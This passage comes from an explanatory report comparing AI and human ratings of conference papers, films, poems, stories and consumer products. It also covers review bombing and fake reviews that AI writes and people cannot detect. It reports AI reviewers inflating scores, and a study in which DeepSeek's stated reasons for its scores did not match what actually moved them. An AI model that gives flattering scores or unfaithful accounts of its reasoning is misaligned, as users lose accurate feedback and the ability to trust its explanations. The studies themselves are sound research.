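Corrections don't always go that far. *Queen Cleopatra*, a documentary series that cast a Black actress in the title role, scores 1.2 out of ten on IMDb, where 93.7 per cent of its 88,000 votes were for one star. It scores 45 out of 100 on Metacritic. When the director complained, IMDb replied that its usual safeguards had applied.

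Small campaigns are even harder to catch. Goodreads lets people rate books before publication, and the publishing expert Jane Friedman told KPBS (2023) that its efforts to stop attacks on famous writers would miss low-level attacks on other writers. Goodreads (2025) has since announced that people who rate an unpublished book must confirm that they have read it. That will discourage impulsive ratings, but a determined attacker can lie. Goodreads' *Rating and Review Guidelines* also allow it to temporarily stop accepting ratings when it detects unusual activity.

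### Fake reviews written by AI

A fake review can do similar damage without a crowd. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to distinguish real product reviews from ones a language model had written. Participants were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better.

People were suspicious of positive reviews and easily fooled by fake negative ones, while models tended to classify reviews as real. An assistant that summarises customer reviews is therefore likely to include most fakes, and asking it to leave out suspicious ones won't help much. Newer models may detect older fakes more easily, but they can also write new ones.

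Meng and colleagues cite a British government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites is fake, including those by paid human writers, and that most of the fakes are positive. If a product has 90 honest reviews, 18 of them five-star, ten fake five-star reviews would raise the five-star share from 20 to 28 per cent. If it had only ten honest reviews, two of them five-star, the same ten fakes would raise the share from 20 to 60 per cent.

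### Which distortions can be corrected

Differences in generosity are the easiest to correct if each person has rated many works. A website can estimate how far above average someone's ratings usually are and subtract that amount. NeurIPS chairs have made adjustments like this since at least 2005.

A website can also correct for an imbalance between known groups by giving each its proper weight, as in the earlier example of men's and women's ratings. This requires knowing who the raters are, and according to Follows, IMDb no longer publishes votes by age and gender. Reweighting also assumes that the women who vote have the same opinions as the women who don't.

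Meng and colleagues recommend that websites counter fake reviews by verifying purchases. Rotten Tomatoes similarly shows ratings from confirmed ticket buyers first when it has them. Verification makes fraud more expensive, though a seller can still pay people to buy a product and praise it. Sudden bursts of votes can reveal coordinated attacks, but no formula can reliably separate an honest one-star vote from a malicious one.

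The opinions of people who never post are the hardest to recover, but one remedy is to ask them. In October 2019, the video game store Steam started prompting players for reviews, and the number of reviews across the store rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000 a day. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, inferred that the prompt appeared after about three hours of play, and compared reviews written just before and just after that point. The number written just after that point rose to 4.25 times the number written just before, and the gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews grew by 6.6 percentage points.

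The prompt drew reviews from players who would not usually write one, but only if they had played for three hours, and many people who dislike a game give up sooner. It also made the score respond more slowly to changes in a game. When reviews by players in their first two hours shifted in a given month, reviews written just after the three-hour mark shifted 73 per cent as much before the prompt was introduced, and 18 per cent as much afterwards. Asking more people therefore gives a fuller record, but not a random sample.

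Statistical methods can help only with an assumption about the people who don't post reviews. In *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, Guo, Kong and Liu (2025) assume that everyone, whatever their opinion, has at least some minimum chance of posting. Suppose this minimum is 20 per cent, and a film has 80 favourable reviews and 20 unfavourable ones. If everyone who liked the film posted a review, but only 20 per cent of those who disliked it did, then 80 of 180 viewers liked it, or 44 per cent. If the rates were reversed, 400 of 420 viewers liked it, or 95 per cent.

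When nobody knows how many people saw the film, the method of Guo and colleagues averages the lowest and highest possible shares of viewers who liked it, here 44 and 95 per cent, which gives about 70 per cent. This limits the worst possible error, but the reviews fit both extremes equally well. An assistant that has only these reviews should say that eight in ten of the people who reviewed the film liked it, not that eight in ten viewers did.

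## How AI scores for scientific papers compare with reviewers' scores

Peer-review scores avoid some of the problems that distort ratings on websites. Conferences assign papers to reviewers, so reviewers can't score only the work they expect to love or hate, and they all fill in the same form. ICLR is especially useful because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Each submission typically has three or four reviews (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*). Other large machine-learning conferences publish few of their rejected papers, which makes it hard to tell whether an AI reviewer scores weak papers too highly.

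ICLR's records have flaws too. Reviewers can change their scores after the authors reply, and only the final score stays public. Some "human" reviews are also partly AI-written. Sharma and colleagues estimated from the reviews' vocabulary that 27 per cent of reviews at the latest ICLR in their data contained a substantial amount of AI text. For papers written without much AI help, scores in these reviews were about 0.25 points higher than in other reviews. If reviewers' use of AI caused the difference, it raised the average human score by only about 0.07 points.

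### Three models on the same papers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for oral presentation, which is more prestigious. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed the decisions from the files, turned off web search and gave every model the same instructions. The models rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 means marginally below the standard for acceptance and 6 marginally above it. These were the median scores:

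| Papers | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Accepted as posters | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted as oral presentations | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| All accepted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only Gemini showed a general positivity bias. Its median score for rejected papers equalled the reviewers' median for accepted ones, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ detectably from the reviewers' scores for rejected papers or posters, but were lower for oral papers.

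None of the models' scores separated oral papers from posters, although the reviewers' scores did. The comparison favours the reviewers, so this result may not mean that the models fail to recognise excellent work. The reviewers' ratings helped to decide which papers became oral presentations, so they were bound to match those decisions fairly well. Each paper's human score was also the mean of several ratings, while each model rated a paper only once. A single reviewer might do little better than the models, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on only three papers for special presentation.

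Some reviewers gave a 0 or a 10, but no model did. This is a sign of score compression, though reviewers had more chances to give extreme scores because several of them rated each paper.

The study uses the mean of the human scores for each paper, so it compares only the spread of scores across papers. It can't show whether a model would identify which papers reviewers disagree about.

The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The published test statistics don't fit 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but they do fit 100 and 50. Assuming those smaller numbers, a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 79 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, 75 per cent for Claude and 69 per cent for Gemini, counting ties as half. In *Style over Substance?*, the equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 71 per cent.

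### How instructions change the scores

A model's generosity depends on its instructions as well as on who made it. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025, using both a longer and a shorter set of instructions. They compared individual AI ratings with individual human ratings, as a fair test of compression requires. The shares they published for each score imply these means, with standard deviations in brackets:

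| Reviewer | Longer instructions | Shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 (1.5) | 6.1 (1.3) |
| Gemma 3 | 6.5 (1.1) | 7.5 (0.7) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.8 (1.5) | 8.2 (0.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 (2.2) | 8.0 (0.3) |

The human reviewers' mean score was 5.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The figures combine years with different rating scales, including a six-point scale at NeurIPS 2025, so the differences between the figures are more informative than their exact values.

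With the longer instructions, GPT-5 had almost no positivity bias and very little compression. Changing about one in ten of its ratings would make its overall distribution match the reviewers', compared with 63 per cent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's scores were more spread out than the reviewers' because it gave 59 per cent of papers an 8 and 15 per cent a 2. With the shorter instructions, it gave 93 per cent of papers an 8, so its scores barely distinguished between papers. Four of the five models became more generous and more compressed when the instructions were shorter. The fifth, OpenReviewer, which was trained on real reviews, came closest to the human distribution and changed little.

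Better instructions can correct a model's average without improving its judgment. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, tried ten sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024. Three of them show the pattern:

| Instructions | Average gap from the reviewers' mean | Rank correlation with the reviewers' mean |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and the review form | +1.46 | 0.377 |
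| Also told to be selective and to choose the lower score when undecided | +0.20 | 0.387 |
| Also given past score patterns and told to lower its first rating, usually by about a point | +0.05 | 0.321 |

The second set removed most of the positivity bias but barely changed how well the model ranked the papers. The third brought the model's average score even closer to the reviewers' average but made the ranking worse. Subtracting 1.46 from every score would have corrected the average just as well.

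Qin and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four overrated the papers with the lowest human scores by about 2.4 to 3.2 points. Some of that gap arises because certain papers happened to get harsh reviewers, and any new reviewer, human or AI, would tend to rate them higher. Relative to the reviewers' scores, the models' scores were also 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for papers with long titles than for papers with short ones, after adjustment for other features of the papers and their authors. This doesn't prove that lengthening a title would raise a paper's score.

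A single word in the instructions can have a larger effect. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) used a service built on OpenAI's GPT-4o models to review ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025. Of about 27,000 reviews written with neutral instructions, only 35 rated the paper below the standard for acceptance, and the most common score was 8 out of 10. When told to write a "NEGATIVE" review, the service gave only scores below the standard, usually 4. When told to write a "POSITIVE" one, it nearly always gave an 8 or 9.

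A paper's wording also affects its AI score. *Style over Substance?* rewrote each paper in a more confident and a more cautious style while trying to keep its content the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average score of 4.6 and the cautious ones 4.2. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21 per cent of papers only in their confident version and 3 per cent only in their cautious version.

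### AI-assisted and fully AI-written reviews

Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted reviews, in which a person can overrule the AI's score, with reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone. Nearly all of GPT-4o's ratings of ICLR 2025 papers were between 6 and 7, however good or bad the paper was. For papers written without much AI help, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.62 points above the human ratings, compared with about 0.25 points above for AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025.

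The AI-assisted reviews were lenient mainly towards weak papers. When another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted reviews did, but the gap disappeared for strong papers. Published reviews can't show whether the people who used AI corrected its scores or decided on their own scores and used it only to polish the text.

AI-assisted reviewers were kinder to weak papers in general, and papers written with AI help were more often weak. These reviewers therefore also seemed to favour papers written with AI, but most of this apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper.

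### Where the studies conflict

The results conflict most clearly for GPT-5. In Żurawicki and colleagues' study, its average score was only 0.1 points above the reviewers' when it had the longer instructions. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, the same version of GPT-5 gave 50 ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 6.8, while the reviewers' average was 4.3.

Part of the difference comes from the human reviewers, who averaged 5.4 in the first study and about a point lower in the second. A model that gave the same scores in both would therefore have looked that much more generous in the second. The instructions also differed. The second study had GPT-5 write the review one field at a time, with each field building on the earlier ones. Nobody has tested both sets of instructions on the same papers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

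A biased score can still be informative. GPT-5's scores for the ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the reviewers' means, and it rated accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.53 points for the reviewers. Llama 4's and Qwen3's scores both averaged 7.9 and hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers. An author could learn something from GPT-5's score after allowing for its upward bias, but no adjustment would make the other two models' scores useful.

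*Style over Substance?*, from October 2026, reports newer models' scores for the papers reworded to suggest a native or non-native writer of English. GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 4.7. Three models that anyone can download gave averages between 6.1 and 8.0. Half of the papers had been accepted. In the sample of 50 ICLR 2026 papers, reviewers gave accepted papers 5.18 on average and rejected ones 3.65, so an evenly divided set would average about 4.4. By that rough standard, GPT-5.5's scores were lower than human reviewers' scores, Claude's were about the same and Gemini's were slightly higher. Positivity bias therefore varies between AI reviewers, even between models from the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, which may behave differently.

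Studies find score compression more consistently. On the ICLR 2026 papers, the standard deviation was 1.9 for human scores, 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. GPT-5's scores were also mildly compressed in the study where they showed almost no positivity bias. The main evidence against a general rule comes from two sources. DeepSeek's scores clustered at 2 and 8, and *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as more dispersed than the reviewers', although the AI scores also bunched between 6 and 8. The models in *PeerCheck* are older, and their scores were easy to shift. Claude gave 58 per cent more 8s when told to act as a PhD student.

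### Disagreement about the same paper

To test whether each model rated papers like another human reviewer, Żurawicki and colleagues measured agreement among the people who reviewed a paper, with and without the model's rating. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The ICLR reviewers alone averaged 0.34. Adding GPT-5 with the longer instructions raised this to 0.36, while adding DeepSeek lowered it to 0.14.

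GPT-5 therefore agreed with the reviewers at least as well as they agreed with one another. It may have seen some of the older reviews in training, which could explain why the improvement shrank from 0.023 for ICLR 2021 to 0.004 for ICLR 2025. But it still matched the human level of agreement on the newest papers.

A model's scores can fit in with a panel's without reproducing the panel's range of opinion. Asking the model to review the same paper several times might produce that range. *Style over Substance?* collected ten reviews of each of ten papers from every model. The scores for a single paper typically had a standard deviation of 0.48 for GPT-5.5, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

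Data from Qin and colleagues allow a rough comparison with human reviewers. Two people reviewing the same ICLR 2024 paper differed by 1.40 points on average. If ratings of a paper follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of 1.40/1.13, or about 1.24. Repeated scores from GPT-5.5 or Claude would therefore suggest less than half the real disagreement. Gemini's figure matches the human one, though the papers came from different years, but a model could also match it by adding random noise to its scores. For the scores to be useful to an author, they would have to vary most on the papers reviewers disagree about most, which the experiment didn't test.

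### What AI and human reviewers criticise

AI models and human reviewers can give similar scores but criticise different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in the reviews into 14 themes. The models more often criticised papers for too few comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviewers more often raised computing costs.

Chen and colleagues' count of common terms seems to contradict this. "Baseline" was among the reviewers' top 15 terms but not in the top 15 of any of the three models, which all used "theoretical" most. However, they counted words in whole reviews, and a reviewer can mention a baseline without complaining about it. The models were also older, so AI reviewers' priorities may have changed.

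AI reviewers find many of the problems that people find, partly because they list more points. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 raised 52 per cent of the weaknesses that the ICLR reviewers mentioned between them, while a single human reviewer raised 27 per cent of those mentioned by the other reviewers. But GPT-5's typical review contained 36 points and a human's contained 11. When the researchers limited each reviewer to the same number of weaknesses, GPT-5 did about as well as a person.

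Across ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 raised 46 per cent of the human concerns classed as essential, but only 12 per cent of the minor ones. It proposed a remedy for every weakness, while people did so for 69 per cent. AI reviewers asked for new experiments or analyses more often than human reviewers, who were more likely to ask for clarification or changes to the text. An author who followed the AI's advice might therefore spend weeks on experiments when clearer writing would have satisfied the reviewers.

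Żurawicki and colleagues reported much higher overlap, with GPT-5 covering 93 per cent of the weaknesses in human reviews and DeepSeek 70 per cent. Both studies used another AI model to decide whether two criticisms made the same point, but the models and instructions differed. A looser standard for a match would produce a higher figure, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

None of these figures shows whether the extra criticisms were correct. Some may identify real flaws that every reviewer missed, and others may be mistaken. An author checking a draft may welcome all 36 points, but one trying to predict the reviews needs to know which points reviewers are likely to raise.

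## How AI opinions of films, books and products compare with people's

Films, books and products have no equivalent of conference reviews, so researchers compare AI opinions of them with whatever record of human opinion is available, such as a critics' list, a website's ratings, magazine editors' choices or a consumer survey. The choice matters because a model's opinions can match those of critics but differ from the public's.

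### Which films the models choose

Jee and Shaw built their list of 200 films from two sources. One was *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, a website that combines critics' lists and ballots into a ranking of 1,000 films. The other was Box Office Mojo's ranking of films by worldwide revenue. This gave them three groups:

| Group | Films | Median IMDb rating | Median number of IMDb votes |
|---|---|---|---|
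| Acclaimed hits (on both lists) | 40 | 8.30 | 1,242,591 |
| Acclaimed but obscure films (critics' list only) | 80 | 7.81 | 26,432 |
| Commercial hits (revenue list only) | 80 | 6.98 | 312,582 |

Each of eight models saw only the titles and years of two films at a time, in random order, and had to say which it preferred. Each made 20,000 choices. To turn these into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every film *i* a strength *πᵢ* and assumes that

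P(*i* beats *j*) = *πᵢ* / (*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*)

A film with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a film with a strength of 1 in three pairings out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so a film that wins half its pairings against strong opponents ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents.

All eight models favoured acclaimed but obscure films over commercial hits. This table shows how often the obscure film won:

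| Developer | Larger model | Obscure film won | Smaller model | Obscure film won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% | Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% | Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% |

The percentages might differ for pairs chosen at random, because the later rounds mostly matched films of similar strength. Across all the models, the highest-ranked films included *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Pather Panchali*, and the lowest-ranked included *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*. Commercial success made little difference to films that critics admired. Acclaimed hits won between 41 and 61 per cent of their pairings with acclaimed but obscure films, depending on the model.

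Each developer's larger model favoured the obscure films more than its smaller one did. This may be because larger models have learned more about films that few people discuss. OpenAI's results fit this explanation. The obscure films' share of wins against commercial hits was 17.5 percentage points higher with the larger model than with the smaller one, while the share for acclaimed hits, which even a small model should know, was only 0.7 points higher. For Anthropic's models, both shares rose by about 12 points, so better knowledge of obscure films can't be the whole explanation.

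### Whose opinion the film rankings echo

The models didn't simply prefer the best-known films, since the typical commercial hit had about twelve times as many IMDb votes as the typical obscure film. But this doesn't prove that they follow critics instead of the public, because IMDb users also rate the acclaimed films higher. A model that always chose the film with the higher IMDb rating would usually pick the acclaimed one too.

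To separate these influences, Jee and Shaw predicted each film's strength from its group, era, number of IMDb votes and IMDb rating. The rating was the strongest single predictor, and including it raised the share of variation explained from 40.5 to 54.0 per cent. Among films with the same era, votes and rating, the acclaimed but obscure ones were still about 0.7 standard deviations stronger than the commercial hits. The models' choices therefore resembled the opinions of IMDb users, with an extra preference for films that critics have singled out.

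IMDb users aren't the general public, however, and the rating of a film like *Pather Panchali*, made in Bengali in 1955, comes mostly from people who like such films. The analysis also didn't adjust for language. Only 12 of the 80 acclaimed but obscure films were in English, compared with 69 of the 80 commercial hits, so some of the apparent preference for critics' favourites could be a preference for films in other languages.

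The question's wording mattered more than these details. For the four larger models, rankings from the three versions that asked for a preference correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.88 on average, but at only about 0.26 to 0.31 with the ranking from the version that asked for a recommendation to a general audience. These models can therefore distinguish a preference from a recommendation for most people, but a user who asks for "a good film" hasn't said which they want. An assistant could cover both by saying, "Critics rank the first film higher, but most people would probably enjoy the second one more."

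A film's strength, like an average rating, doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The models saw only titles and years, so they could judge films only by what they had learned about them in training, which is mostly what people have written.

### Film reviews written by AI

A smaller study of older models shows that AI-written reviews don't all have the same tone. Sands, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of LLMs for generating movie reviews*, gave three models the subtitles or screenplays of six well-known films, including *Titanic* and *Nomadland*. Each model wrote positive, neutral and negative reviews in the voices of five characters. The researchers then used a program that estimates which emotions a text expresses to compare these reviews with ones by IMDb users:

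| Reviewer | Joy | Disgust | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| IMDb users | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o's reviews were more joyful than people's, and the other two models' were less joyful. All three models expressed more disgust than people did. We can infer little from this about what verdicts the models would have reached on their own, because the researchers told them whether each review should be favourable. Two of the five characters were an internet troll and a right-wing extremist, which may account for some of the disgust. Surprise was at least four times as strong in the IMDb reviews as in the models', and this difference is harder to attribute to the instructions.

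Despite the differences in tone, people couldn't reliably tell AI reviews from human ones. When 50 people guessed whether a person or an AI had written each of five reviews, they were right about 51 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy ranged from 22 to 80 per cent, and AI reviews were easiest to spot when they contained phrases like "Okay, here's my review".

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) provides more evidence against a general positivity bias. It compared AI and human ratings of how stimulating videos were. Gemini's ratings averaged 2.66, while people's averaged 3.51. Qwen's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for people. Although Gemini's ratings were too low, they correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.38) than Qwen's did (0.24).

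### Poems on which editors and readers disagree

Poetry offers a clearer test of whose opinion models follow, because editors and ordinary readers favoured different poems in one set of 90. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a prestigious magazine, thirty from magazines that pay a few dollars per poem, and thirty from a beginners' forum, where they had received no positive comments. In an earlier experiment, readers without special expertise tended to rate the forum poems highest and the *Poetry* ones lowest. The correlation between their quality ratings and the source's prestige was −0.33.

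In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rank the poems by quality, fifteen at a time. Each poem's average position over about 17 rankings correlated with prestige at 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. A single ranking would probably follow prestige less closely. The models may also have seen some of these poems in training, along with where they were published.

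If editors set the standard, the models judged the poems much better than the readers did. But the same rankings would be misleading as predictions of what such readers will enjoy, because they would tend to put the readers' favourites last. An assistant that ranks poems like an editor helps someone who wants to submit work to *Poetry*, but not necessarily someone choosing a poem for a wedding.

The models were less discerning when they judged poems one at a time. They had to call each poem good, medium or bad, using definitions that matched the three sources. GPT-4o called 42 of the 90 poems medium and only 11 bad, and Claude called 47 medium and 20 bad. Two older versions of GPT-4 together called only one poem bad. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with prestige, and Claude's had 0.57. Sawicki and colleagues suspect that training had made the models less likely to criticise. Asking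 for a ranking avoids this problem because the model has to put some poem last.

### How stable an AI's opinion of a story is

An AI system that is forced to rank works may rank them differently each time. Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, asked six AI systems to score ten science fiction stories out of 100, in seven separate sessions on the same day. Within a session, a system couldn't give two stories the same score. The stories were unpublished, so the systems couldn't rely on their reputations.

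Google's NotebookLM gave identical scores every time, although stored answers might explain some of this consistency. For Grok 3, the average rank correlation between two sessions was 0.83. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was only 0.10, so a user who asked it twice for the best story would often have got different answers.

Otsuka also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of all seven sessions taken together, and got 0.69 for ChatGPT-4.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula used earlier for Goodreads ratings, this implies a correlation of only about 0.24 between any two sessions. The lower figure is the relevant one because a user normally asks once. The ban on ties may have exaggerated the instability, because a system that would have rated two stories equally still had to rank one above the other.

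No people rated these stories, so the experiment can't show whether the AI rankings resembled human ones. It does show that some systems can be much more consistent than others. The variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers could simply be noise, as with repeated AI reviews of the same paper.

### When a model's reasons don't match its scores

Users often want an assistant's reasons as well as its verdict, but the stated reasons may not have determined the verdict. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1 to evaluate 30 texts ranging from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its reasoning about the best texts often included praise for their precise vocabulary.

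To test whether vocabulary affected the scores, Moëll rewrote passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Each rewritten version weakened one feature, except for a final version that weakened them all. DeepSeek scored the originals and the rewritten passages out of ten, in five separate runs:

| What the rewriting did | Average fall in score |
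|---|---|
| Simplified the vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Removed imagery | 0.56 |
| Made the rhythm uniform | 1.99 |
| Made the author's voice generic | 2.34 |
| Simplified the sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

Simplifying the vocabulary had the smallest effect, despite DeepSeek's praise for it. Scores from a second model, Qwen's QwQ, fell by almost the same amount, 0.40 points. But replacing "spiteful" with "mean" alters a passage less than breaking up its sentences does, so part of the gap between the effects of vocabulary and structure may come from how the passages were rewritten.

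The effects also varied by author. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. Human readers might well respond the same way, but Moëll didn't ask any, so the experiment shows a mismatch between the model's reasons and its scores but can't show one between the model and people.

Some texts may have scored higher because they were famous. DeepSeek named the author or work in its reasoning for six of the original 30 texts, all of them literary fiction or prestigious journalism. The six included four of the five literary passages, which averaged 9.5. The fifth, by James Baldwin, went unnamed and scored 8. Moëll also wrote imitations of the five literary authors, which averaged 7.8 over repeated runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Recognition could explain that gap, but the imitations may also have been worse. The section "Praise for the user's own work"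 covers what happens when evaluators are told who wrote a text.

An accurate description of a novel's style can help a reader decide whether to read it, even if the style didn't determine the score. But a writer who asks how to improve a story needs to know what would change a reader's opinion. The praise for vocabulary suggests that a model's explanation of its score is an unreliable guide to what would change that score, let alone a reader's opinion.

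### Predicting one reader's rating

An assistant that knows a user's past opinions can try to predict that user's rating instead of echoing critics or crowds. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models five of a person's past ratings of films, books or recipes and asked them to predict another. Adding the text of the person's past reviews improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for every model and every kind of item. For OpenAI's o3 predicting film ratings, the correlation rose by 0.147 and the typical error fell by 13 per cent. Reviews helped even when the earlier films weren't much like the new one.

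With the reviews, o3 predicted film ratings more accurately than two simpler methods, one of which repeated the average of the person's five earlier ratings. For books and recipes, the models had larger errors than this average. Most people in those data gave nearly everything top marks, so a high guess was usually close. But the average predicts the same rating for every book, so it can't help a reader choose between two of them.

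Ryu and Yanaka also found that models, especially small ones, tended to predict better if they first wrote the review the person might have written. Research on products suggests that writing an answer before scoring it can also bring a model closer to a whole group's opinions.

### Asking for words instead of a number

Companies often ask consumers how likely they would be to buy a proposed product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could reproduce the results of such surveys. The researchers, from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 American participants in total.

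When the researchers asked for a number, both models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. GPT-4o's average was 2.96, less positive than the 4.0 average of the people it was supposed to imitate.

The researchers got a more realistic distribution with a method they call semantic similarity rating, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a survey participant's details, such as age and income, and show it the product.
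2. Ask how likely it would be to buy the product, and let it answer briefly in words.
3. Convert the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
4. Measure how similar the answer is to five reference sentences, one for each score from 1 to 5.
5. Turn the five similarities into shares that add up to 100 per cent.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with other sets of reference sentences, six sets in all, and average the shares. Then average over all the simulated participants.

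If *sᵣ* is the similarity to the reference sentence for score *r*, and *s*_min is the lowest of the five similarities, the share for that score is

*p*(*r*) = (*sᵣ* − *s*_min) / Σ*ₖ* (*sₖ* − *s*_min)

Suppose the answer is "I'd probably buy it", and its similarities to the five sentences are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting 0.50 from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives shares of 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 per cent, with an average score of 4.0.

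Maier and colleagues compared this method with asking for a number directly, and with having the same model convert its written answer into a number:

| Method | Match to the distribution (GPT-4o) | Match to the distribution (Gemini) | Match to product differences (GPT-4o) | Match to product differences (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 0.26 | 0.39 | 82% | 80% |
| Model scores its own written answer | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% | 92% |
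| Semantic similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% | 91% |

The match to the distribution is 1 minus the largest gap, at any score, between the share of people and the share of simulated participants who gave that score or lower. If 26 per cent of people answered 3 or lower and a model always answered 3, the largest gap would be 0.74 and the match would be 0.26. The match to product differences is the correlation between the model's and people's average scores for the products, expressed as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human participants.

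The better distribution doesn't prove that the models reproduced disagreement among consumers. In the worked example, a single sentence produced scores from 2 to 5. If 1,000 simulated participants all wrote that sentence, the method would still report a range of opinion, even though they all agreed.

Another experiment shows why matching the distribution isn't enough. When the researchers left out the participants' personal details, Gemini's match to the distribution improved from 0.80 to 0.91, but its match to the differences between products fell from 91 to 16 per cent, or to 50 per cent with the best set of reference sentences. Its ratings resembled how people rate personal care products in general but contained much less information about which ones they preferred. A company choosing between products would therefore be better off including the personal details, even though the resulting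 distribution is less realistic.

The method also depends on reference sentences that the researchers adjusted by hand for these 57 surveys, and these may work less well for other products. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), replacing formal reference sentences with natural-sounding ones improved accuracy by 29 percentage points. Scores assigned by language models also varied less in that study, with a variance of 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.87 for semantic similarity. The study attributes this to the models' scores being artificially precise. However, semantic similarity scored only 65 to 77 per cent of 69 test answers correctly, compared with 87 per cent for Claude and 83 per cent for GPT-4o, so some of its extra variance may be error.

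### How summaries change the tone of reviews

Many shoppers encounter AI opinions of products as summaries of other customers' reviews. A summary should keep the reviewer's tone, but doesn't always. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models by having them summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, one at a time. GPT-4o mini then classified each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

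The tone changed in 14.5 to 16.0 per cent of summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, and in 34.5 per cent of those by Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Here are the changes grouped by direction, as shares of all summaries:

| Model | Positive to neutral | All changes that made the tone less favourable | All changes that made it more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
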